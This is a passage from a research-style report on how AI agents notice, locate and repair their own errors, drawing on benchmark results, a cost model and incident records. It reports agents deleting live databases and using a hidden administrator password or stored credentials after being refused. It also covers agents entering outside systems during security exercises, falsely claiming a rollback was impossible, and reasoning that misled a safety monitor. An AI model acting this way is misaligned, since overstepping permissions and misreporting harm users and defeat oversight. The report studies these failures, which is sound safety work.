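In the billing job, the agent could notice and locate the error from the message at step 42. There was no such signal for the London records. Researchers can separate the stages of recovery by giving an agent the result of one, such as the location of the error, and measuring how much more often it then recovers.

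### Visible and silent faults

Faulty tools are convenient for testing whether agents notice errors, because researchers can control how visible each fault is. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks. Each task required a chain of simulated tools, for example to look up a share price and convert it to euros, and the researchers made tools in the chain fail. Visible faults returned an error code, while silent faults returned a correctly formatted reply with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults disappeared if the agent called the tool again, and others were permanent. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully, switched to other tools that did the same job or, where there were none, stopped and reported the problem.

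These faults begin outside the agent, but an agent that accepts a wrong reply and builds on it makes an error of its own. The table shows average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

| Fault | Disappears on retry | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Calling the tool again repairs a fault that disappears on retry, whether the fault is visible or silent. The gap of more than 50 points in the first column must therefore come mostly from agents not noticing that the reply was wrong.

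The warning usually helped, but silent faults remained much harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when every tool worked. With a temporary visible fault, it completed 49% without the warning and 76% with it. With a temporary silent fault, it completed 6% without the warning and 28% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the warning on temporary silent faults, rising from 7% to 43%, but still fell well below the 71% it completed when every tool worked.

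Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in tasks completed without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. These models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

A negative stock count is a sign of error that the agent can notice. The agent saw no such sign in the billing job, because every record it read was consistent with its assumption about time zones.

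### Taking over after an agent's own error

An agent's own errors are harder to study, because they differ from run to run. OS-RecoveryEval, the benchmark that *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* introduced in October 2026, deals with this by recreating the state of a computer after an error and letting an agent continue from there. The tasks take place in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications, including a bank, a mailbox and an office suite, and the runs average about 60 steps. The researchers built and ran the test as follows:

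1. Six models attempted each of 184 tasks three times. Where all three attempts failed, the researchers kept the one that came closest to success. This gave them 619 failed runs.
2. Annotators identified the root cause of each failure, meaning the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task.
3. The researchers corrected any other errors before that point, then replayed the run to the root cause or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after it. They skipped points that came after the error had become obvious. This produced 2,250 takeover states.
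4. The model that had made the error took over from each state, with the recorded steps as its own history, and tried to complete the task. It did this once without a hint, once with a notice that an earlier step contained an error, and once with the step, the application and the type of error.

A model recovered only if it met every requirement of the task.

In one failed run, the user wanted a memo listing the most expensive recurring charges on a bank account, and a self-mocking post about them on a professional network. The bank's website listed seven automatic payments. The agent opened none of them and left the bank at step 14. At step 32 it wrote down four subscriptions, with prices, that appeared nowhere on the computer. It saved this list as the memo at step 54 and published the post at step 64. To repair the error after that, it would have had to return to the bank, read the seven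 payments and rewrite the memo, with the post already public.

Errors in these runs took a median of 17 steps to surface, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. Slips such as clicking the wrong button made up just 19% of root causes. The rest were misreadings of the screen, faulty plans, and runs that stopped too early or ran out of steps. One agent typed a command that never reached the terminal, assumed it was still running, and waited 96 steps at an empty prompt.

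Without a hint, the models' reasoning mentioned a problem in only 20% to 38% of states. When the models took over right after the error and noticed it, GPT-5.5 needed about nine steps on average to notice, and EvoCUA-32B, a model specialised for computer use, needed 42. Models did not always recover after noticing an error. EvoCUA-32B noticed a problem in 28% of its states but recovered from fewer than 5%.

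### Knowing where the error is

The table shows how often each model recovered with each level of hint.

| Model | States | No hint | Notice of an error | Location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 22% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 24% | 30% | 41% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
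| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Telling the first three models that there was an error raised their combined recovery rate from 18% to 24%, and telling them which step was wrong and in what way raised it to 37%. Locating the error was thus a bigger obstacle for them than noticing that there was one. Even with all this information, they failed to recover in 63% of states.

In some of those failures, the model may have repaired the error and then failed at something else, since each model had already failed the same task three times. The scores are also noisy, because each model had only one attempt per state and level of hint, and an AI judge decided whether it had succeeded. On 245 attempts that people also scored, the judge and the people each passed 29, but they agreed on only 22 of those passes.

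The hints helped with different kinds of error. When the six models took over immediately after the error, they made 48 recoveries without a hint, 33 of them from slips such as wrong clicks. The notice added 15, nearly all from misread screens, which an agent can fix by looking again. The location added 23 more, 19 of them from faulty plans. No model recovered from a faulty plan unaided, probably because nothing on the screen contradicts a plan that the agent is carrying out correctly.

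In about two thirds of the states, the error had spread from one application to another. No agent recovered from such an error without going back to the application where it began. Unaided agents went back in 33% of runs, and otherwise worked only on the later documents. Telling agents that there was an error raised this share to 39%, and telling them where it was raised it to 93%. With or without these hints, only about one in ten of the agents that went back recovered. A person who tells an agent where its error is can therefore expect it to look in the right place, but may still have to help with the repair.

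Recovery also became rarer as more steps passed. The three strongest models together recovered from 23% of states immediately after the error and 10% after 20 steps (3 of 30), and no model recovered from any of the 180 states at 25 steps. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and the researchers think that losing sight of the error was a major reason for the drop to zero. The evidence for a sudden drop is thin, because only 19 of those 180 states belong to the three strongest models. If their true recovery rate were still 10%, there would be about a 14% chance of all 19 attempts failing. The other three models' recovery rate was already near zero at 20 steps (2 of 217 states).

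### An ability that agents rarely use

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested repair separately from the rest of the task. They took an agent's successful runs, picked a moment in each, and had the same model deliberately take a wrong action. GPT-5.4 took two wrong actions, and a longer version of the test used up to five. The agent then had a few steps to return the computer to its earlier state. It passed if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of the original run still completed the task. The replay catches changes that a screenshot would miss, such as an altered settings file.

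Agents that carried on with the task rarely restored the earlier state. With at most two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 27% of the time, GPT-5.4 18% and the small model Qwen3.5-9B 12%. With up to ten steps, all three fell to between 5% and 7%. Part of this fall may be due to the test itself, because an agent that fixes the mistake and moves on has left the earlier state by the time the researchers check. The figures may therefore understate how often agents got back on course.

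When the researchers told the agents to restore the earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it, the success rate rose by about 18 points on average. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have an ability to recover that they do not use unless prompted. However, the agents no longer had to notice or locate the error, because they already knew that something needed undoing and what the result should look like.

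An agent that restores a state badly can also make things worse. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu after the restoration, but the agent acted as if the menu were still open and scrolled to find a font. The researchers built a system in which a second model watched for errors and triggered a restoration. Success rates rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 70% to 72%) and Qwen3.5-9B (from 39% to 42%), but fell for EvoCUA-32B (from 55% to 52%) and UI-TARS-1.5-7B (from 17% to 16%), the two models that were worst at restoring states. Each result averages only two runs, and the changes are within the usual variation between runs.

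EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B also gained less from the instruction to restore. Both had extra training in completing computer tasks, and Bang and colleagues suggest that practising only moving forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether the extra training was the cause.

### Training on successes and training on repairs

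OS-RecoveryEval tested training in a better-controlled way, starting every version from the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Without extra training, the model completed 9% of tasks from a clean start and recovered from 2 of its 571 takeover states (0.35%). Fine-tuning on successful runs raised clean-start success to 14% but left the recovery rate unchanged, as the theory of imitation learning would predict. The recovery rate was already too close to zero for this result to show whether such training weakens recovery.

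The researchers then trained the model on repairs. They joined short computer tasks into 477 longer workflows, in which one application's output feeds into the next, and recorded the correct value at every step. The six models attempted these workflows, and a program traced each failure to its root cause. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B started from states after the error and tried up to 24 times per state to repair the damage, with increasingly detailed hints. If every attempt failed, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, tried once. The 8,577 repairs that passed an automatic check, 78% of them by the Qwen model, became the training set, OS-RecoveryTrain. As in ReflectPO, the researchers removed the hints before training.

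Training on these repairs raised the recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.3%, and the share of states in which the model noticed an error from 20% to 32%. The benefit shrank as errors got older. The trained model recovered from 16% of states immediately after the error, 14% after 5 steps, 10% after 10 and 5% after 15, but still none after 20 or 25.

Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the difference between them comes from the kind of examples. This is good evidence that a model can learn to recover. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the model learned by copying recorded repairs.

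Training on repairs also raised the success rate on clean starts to 24%, a larger gain than training on successes produced. The trained model may now be fixing errors that occur in ordinary runs, but the recorded repairs also include a lot of ordinary work on the task, which could explain some of the gain.

In one case, the trained model took over from the stronger Kimi-K3 on a task where the user had asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. On its own, Kimi-K3 opened the restaurant's menu instead of checking past orders, put together a plausible meal, and reported success at step 43. The trained model took over right after the mistake at step 3, opened the past orders, found that half of them included the same salad, and ordered it. It had nothing to undo, and when an agent takes over this early, recovery can simply mean making a better next choice.

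A high recovery rate on this benchmark can also be misleading. The researchers trained another version on workflows that had not gone through their quality checks. It recovered from 13% of states, more than the main version, but completed only 17% of tasks from a clean start. It often redid earlier work whether or not anything was wrong. This habit helps on the benchmark, where every history contains an error, but in ordinary work it wastes time and can spoil correct results.

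### Repairing without finishing, and finishing without repairing

OS-RecoveryEval counts only completed tasks, so it cannot show whether an agent failed at the repair or later. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, November 2026) is a benchmark that scores the repair and the later work separately. It draws on 4,568 runs by ten open-weight models on three sets of tasks: customer service with a simulated customer (τ²-bench), scripted requests to change data through software tools (BFCL), and errands across everyday apps (AppWorld). A program looked for changes to stored data that should not have happened. In one case, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool returned a success message.

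The researchers selected 129 such errors and saved the state immediately after each. They also checked in advance whether each error could be fixed. They carried out a working fix for 57, proved from the software's code that 15 could not be fixed, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable.

Twelve models then continued from these states with one of four levels of help: none, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, a notice identifying that action, or a repair plan. The plan described what the action had changed, how to undo it (if the researchers knew a way) and when to consult the customer. The study included 5,760 runs. To recover fully, an agent had to correct the error, leave other data intact and finish the task. In customer service, it also had to tell the customer about the error, follow the company's rules and make no false claims.

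| Help | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | Other 11 models: corrected | Other 11 models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 8.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, did not attempt the AppWorld tasks, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the other models'. They also include errors that no agent could have fixed. With a plan, it corrected 81% of the customer-service and BFCL errors that had a known fix and fully recovered from 54%. But on 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, every model that faced them failed at every level of help.

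Knowing the error's location helped much less in SecondChance than in OS-RecoveryEval, possibly because the hints were worded differently. The hints in OS-RecoveryEval included the error's type and an instruction to identify and fix it. The notice in SecondChance only stated that an earlier action "was a mistake", so the agent still had to work out what was wrong with the action and decide to do something about it. Of the 38 customer-service errors, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 9 without help and 14 when it knew the location. The other models corrected none in either case.

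Many agents corrected the error but then failed to finish the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 customer-service errors but never met the customer's goal. In BFCL, agents with a plan made 72 corrections but left the task unfinished in 35 of those cases.

Two further experiments on 18 BFCL errors help explain this. When the researchers gave ten models the exact tool calls for the repair instead of a plan, corrections rose by 14 points, but full recoveries rose by only 3, which could be chance. When they made the repair themselves and let the models continue, task success was 44 points higher than without help, so at least 44% of these runs finished the task. Many agents could do the remaining work but had trouble making a repair and then resuming the task.

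In AppWorld, agents left the original error in place in 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests. In some of these runs, the error was a duplicate payment. A reward based on such tests would give an agent no reason to repair the error.

Without a plan, most models rarely told the customer about the error. On customer-service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of its runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of runs but never corrected it. In about a quarter of its runs, it made further changes to the affected line or account, such as turning on roaming for the same line again.

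### Repairs that come undone, and errors with no repair

Most corrections lasted until the end of the run. Agents with a plan corrected the error in 168 runs and later undid the correction in 18 of them, 13 of which were in BFCL. Even when the researchers had made the repair, agents undid it in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 of those 20 ended with the error back in place. A person who confirms a repair halfway through a run therefore can't assume it will last to the end.

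Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 BFCL errors through the original runs to see how long each remained fixable. Fourteen were still fixable at the end. Nine became unfixable as soon as the agent made them, and the other seven became unfixable at a point the researchers could not determine. In the three-state model, each of the 23 errors with clear timing either sent the agent straight to the lost state or stayed repairable throughout. To prevent the nine immediately unfixable errors, a person watching the run would have had to step in before the agent acted.

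However, the standard for a fix was strict. In one of the nine cases, a user asked the agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that it had updated the watchlist. The agent could cancel the order but not delete its record, so the researchers classed the error as impossible to fix. A real customer might have been satisfied with a cancellation, so nine in 30 is not a good estimate of how often agents do irreversible harm. Real systems also have deadlines that this simulation lacks. For example, a payment may be easy to stop until the bank processes it.

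### Why these recovery rates are so low

In OS-RecoveryEval, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from less than a quarter of their takeover states, while *When to Intervene?* found that agents resolved 54.8% of their errors by themselves. Much of the difference may come from which errors each study includes. OS-RecoveryEval uses only errors that an agent failed to undo in a run that then failed, so it leaves out every error that the agent noticed and fixed.

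A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that an agent makes 100 errors. It repairs each of 56 easy ones with a probability of 90% and each of 44 hard ones with a probability of 10%. Overall, it repairs about 55%. A researcher now collects the errors that the agent did not repair and lets it try again, without any change in its ability:

| Errors included | Easy | Hard | Repair rate on the next attempt |
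|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 44 | 55% |
| Unrepaired after one attempt | 5.6 | 39.6 | 20% |
| Unrepaired after three attempts | 0.06 | 32 | 10% |

OS-RecoveryEval requires three failed attempts, which is somewhat like the last row, although three real attempts can fail because of different errors. The benchmark also skips points after an error has become obvious, when an agent would notice it most easily.

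This selection makes the test harder for better agents, because their remaining failures are harder to recover from. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69%, so the test included only 27 failures from GPT-5.5 but 51 from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's slightly lower recovery rate therefore doesn't mean it is worse at recovering. For the same reason, an agent could improve a great deal without raising its score on its own failures.

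SecondChance avoids that problem by giving every model the same errors, including some from runs that went on to succeed. But it counts only errors that changed stored data. A failed tool call changes nothing, so the benchmark misses everyday slips that produce an error message, such as a mistyped command. Both benchmarks measure how agents cope with errors that are mostly silent, and OS-RecoveryEval covers only those that survived the agent's ordinary self-correction. Neither therefore measures the overall repair rate that the three-state model needs.

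The choice of models lowers the averages too. In OS-RecoveryEval, 83% of the takeover states come from three models that complete fewer than one task in five from a clean start. In SecondChance, ten of the twelve models are open-weight, and several of them are small or much weaker than the best available.

A newer model can do far better on the same errors. Dokme and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol with the older GPT-5.5 on 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, running each model three times per error. Without help, GPT-5.5 corrected the error in none of its 54 runs and GPT-6.1-sol in 27. When told where the error was, GPT-5.5 corrected it in 1 run and GPT-6.1-sol in 38. With a repair plan, the counts rose to 29 and 49. Most of the newer model's advantage was in working out what to repair, since GPT-5.5 could often make the repair once it had a plan. The gap was smaller on 19 BFCL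 errors, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 6 of 57 runs without help and GPT-6.1-sol in 14. The two OpenAI models may differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

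## Which failures remain, and how bad they are

Agents mostly repair errors that they can see and undo, so the failures that remain are more likely to be silent, late or irreversible than their errors as a whole. In the tests with faulty tools, agents recovered from visible faults far more often than from silent ones. The errors that agents miss also tend to do more harm. A crash wastes a few steps, while a wrong assumption about time zones can distort invoices for months. When recovery makes failures rarer, the average remaining failure can therefore be more harmful.

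### Fewer failures, almost as much harm

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a year, and each error it does not repair causes one failure. Ninety are slips that do 1 unit of harm each, nine are faulty plans that do 10 units each, and one is the deletion of a customer database, which does 1,000.

| Errors | Cost of each | Share repaired | Failures left | Loss without repair | Loss with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
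| 90 | 1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 60% | 3.6 | 90 | 36 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **100** | | | **9.1** | **1,180** | **1,040.5** |

Repair prevents 91% of the failures but only 12% of the loss. The mean loss per failure rises from about 12 to 114.

If $n_k$ is the number of errors of kind $k$, $c_k$ the cost of each and $\rho_k$ the share that the agent repairs, the mean loss per failure is

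$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(1-\rho_k)\,c_k}{\sum_k n_k(1-\rho_k)}.$$

This mean stays the same if the agent repairs all kinds of error equally often. It rises if the agent tends to repair serious errors less often than minor ones, and falls if the agent tends to repair them more often. In the example, the agent would have to repair about 94% of database deletions to keep the mean from rising.

The total loss depends almost entirely on the worst error, deletion. If the agent repaired half of the deletions, or made half as many, the total loss would fall by 54% instead of 12%. If a backup reduced the loss per deletion from 1,000 to 10, the total loss left after repair would be about 50.

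People will probably give more work to an agent that fails less often, and 14% more would be enough to raise the expected loss above its level without any repair.

A short trial could easily fail to show all this. If one error in 100 is a deletion, a sample of 100 errors has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer whose sample contained no deletions would see repair cut the loss by more than three quarters.

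The example also assumes that repairs do no harm. The agent makes about 91 repairs, which save 1.5 units each on average. If one repair in 650 caused a loss of 1,000 units, the saving would disappear.

### Repeating an action that already worked

Trying again is the simplest repair, but it does harm if the first attempt worked and only the confirmation got lost. For example, an agent that renews a subscription and resends the request after the connection times out may charge the customer twice.

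*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on faults like this. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once with a fault and once without, to measure recovery only on tasks the agent could otherwise do. In the main study, two small Llama models attempted 12 tasks, such as wiring money or changing a database's structure, and the fault was always a lost confirmation. The agents succeeded in 84% of runs without the fault but only 47% of the matching runs with it. When the agents' software repeated any failed call up to three times, 53% of runs made a change twice.

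Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With simple retries, they duplicated a change in 58% of runs and recovered in 21%. The retry rule was part of the software around the models, so these figures partly reflect that rule, not just the models' judgement.

On four of the tasks, the researchers also varied when the fault struck. The table shows how often the newer models recovered.

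| Response to the fault | Before the change | Partway through | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a request key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An agent can safely retry an action that failed before changing anything. If the failure came after the change was made, it helps to check the current state before retrying. When the action failed partway through, checking worked on only one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent could see that a new service already existed and went on to direct traffic to it. In another, a leftover lock file blocked the repair, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

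A request key is a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. This works only if the service checks the key, and just three of the 12 tasks used services that did. When Sah and colleagues added the check to the services in all 12 tasks, without changing the models, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

### Going back to an earlier state

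A repair can also damage something else. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mini had to fix a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, to test that the library rejected bad input. The agent ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent then made new malformed files, which the library rejected, but their contents did not match the originals. A test that checked only for rejection would have passed, so the repair had hidden an error that was previously visible.

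The researchers' system, AgentRewind, makes recovery safer by saving the agent's files and context each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context and adds the note. In the astronomy task, an agent using AgentRewind returned to the point before the faulty command, kept its repairs to the library, and finished with the original files intact.

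On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 88%. The researchers also continued each of 50 stuck runs from the same point with and without AgentRewind. The agent recovered in 30% of runs with it and 8% without it. Restoring only part of the saved state worked less well. Restoring the context but not the files lowered success to 44%, which was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent's context no longer matched its files.

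Errors were easier to notice in these tasks than they often are, because the benchmark reported the first unmet requirement each time the agent submitted its work. An agent that receives no such report has no reason to rewind.

AgentRewind also restores only the agent's workspace, so it cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service. If an agent sends an invoice and then rewinds to an earlier point, the customer still has the invoice. The agent could send another one unless its note mentions the first.

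### When there is no way back

An agent that posts a confidential staff spreadsheet in a public company channel can delete the message, but people may have already read it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people want an agent to do after it has caused harm like this. In 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans, people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from recurring.

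The researchers trained a small model on these comparisons to choose the best of ten plans. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BackBench, a set of 50 computer tasks that each begin after an agent has done some harm. Human judges preferred runs with the small model to runs without it about 67% of the time, a gain of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. A general-purpose model that chose plans using a written list of criteria gained 75 points.

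These ratings show which recovery plan people preferred, not how much harm it undid. The researchers assumed that something else had already detected the harm. People often disagreed about which plan was better, with an agreement score of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their preference for quick, targeted repairs may also be a poor guide to handling silent errors, where the visible damage can be the smallest part.

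### Data losses in 2025 and 2026

In several well-known incidents, people got their data back only because a copy existed that the agent could not reach. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three:

- In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. It told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data.
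- In February 2026, an agent moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club worked from an outdated record of what was in use. It deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support team restored the data a day later from a snapshot it held internally.
- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem during work on a test system. It found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The hosting provider restored the data from its own backups, then changed its software to delay deletions.

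The PocketOS agent did its damage after hitting an obstacle it could have reported. The Replit agent also wrongly said its error was irreversible, so a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

Other losses began with a missing instruction or a badly formed command. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a safety director at Meta whose agent deleted emails without her approval. She said the agent had lost her instruction to wait when it summarized its conversation history. In another case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, got the path to a folder wrong and deleted the user's home directory. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the user had given the agent full access to his computer.

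*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and separates actual harm from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. Such collections help explain how severe failures happen, but they can't show how often, because an error that an agent repairs within a minute is rarely reported.

Kaya and colleagues therefore tested six small open-weight models on nine database systems, using tasks that contained hazards such as an ambiguous request to clean up. With default settings and no extra backups, the share of trials that permanently lost protected records ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure may be too high, because the test set-up blocked one of the database's default recovery methods. Loss rates varied about as much between models, from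 3% to 17%. More than half of the losses affected only a backup copy of one table.

In a separate test without a model, the researchers applied a fixed list of mistakes to four database systems. The minimum backup arrangements that the vendors recommend reversed every loss of protected records. Restricting agents' permissions stopped them from deleting whole tables on most systems, but ordinary work requires permission to delete individual records. On four systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restrictions hardly changed how often agents lost original records.

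In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent also gave no usable report of what it had done, usually because it reached its turn limit first.

### Pushing past a barrier

"Access denied" can mean that an agent used the wrong password, which it should correct, or that it isn't allowed access. An agent that treats every refusal as a fault will look for a way around it. Kaya and colleagues hid an administrator's password in a table. Agents with restricted permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password.

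OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives examples from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another, a job could not read its files, so the model searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

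In simulations of internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, although the rate remained low. OpenAI counts an action as severe if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. On a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, down from 0.88 for GPT-5.5, but the two models were equally likely to complete a difficult task without overwriting anything.

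Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases. In seven test runs across four incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Anthropic found that the models showed recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. They also showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

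One of the incidents began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, so the task became impossible. The model recognised its error and that it could not complete the task. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. It tried seven more times without success. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to finish and entered a third party's systems.

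Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In replays of the original situation, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. It had identified the company as real but treated the exercise as permission to act. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator lowered it to zero. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

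Biased reasoning can also hide a failure from oversight. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Does training for persistence cause this?

Rewards for finishing a task could plausibly teach an agent to push past barriers. If the reward depends only on the result, getting around a refusal gets the same reward as repairing a fault. The habit of trying another way, which helps when a tool breaks, would then do harm when the agent is denied access.

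OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings partly explains the rise in severe actions. It observed that instructions emphasizing persistence can make the problem worse, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI does not report an experiment that separates the effect of training from other differences between the models.

Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a single cause. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against training having steadily rewarded them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve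 because of design flaws. The model tried to complete them anyway, for example by guessing passwords.

The evidence about reward hacking is stronger. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. In a simulated security exercise, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. Training on one kind of misconduct can therefore lead to another, but cheating on a score is different from repairing errors.

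Anthropic also tested whether training can teach a model when to stop. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of alignment tasks. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake.

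This experiment is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, at least in simulated tests, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the impossible tasks. None of these experiments trained a model to repair its own errors and then measured whether it pushed past more barriers, so the link between learned recovery and this behaviour is still conjecture.

### Do better agents make fewer severe errors?

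The invented example assumed that the agent would get better at repair but make severe errors just as often. Training can also make severe errors rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with a severe flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Coding tasks with a milder flag | 19.46% | 13.62% |
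| Destructive actions in workplace tests | 2.9% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |

The first two rows come from a simulation based on 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which another model flagged misconduct. Severe flags fell from 73 to 34, a drop of 53%, while milder ones fell by 30%, so the average flag became less severe. In the invented example, the average failure became more severe. The last two rows come from tests designed to provoke misconduct, so those rates are much higher than in ordinary use. With OpenAI's default instructions about when to ask for confirmation, neither model took any destructive actions in the workplace tests.

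Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. A harder problem is that the flagging system relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so some of the apparent improvement could be misconduct that the system didn't flag.

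Astra also still made severe errors under pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated security exercises that were very hard to complete by legitimate means. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

Progress has not been steady from one model to the next. Severe actions became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then less common again with Astra. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, Claude Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs, the more capable Mythos 5 in 82%, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. Greater ability alone therefore does not make an agent's errors less severe.

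More work can also offset a lower rate of severe flags. In the simulation, about one Astra task in 1,600 received a severe flag. At that rate, a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six severe flags a day, and Astra would receive as many as Sol if it did a little over twice as much work.

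## How many interventions agents need as they improve

If agents repair more of their own errors, people should have to step in less often. Robot experiments offer the clearest test, because each intervention is a definite event, such as a person taking over the controls or putting a dropped part back on the table. Researchers can count these events while a robot practises the same task. Records from coding agents cover much more work, but the tasks, users and software change during the count.

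### Learning to undo and learning to ask

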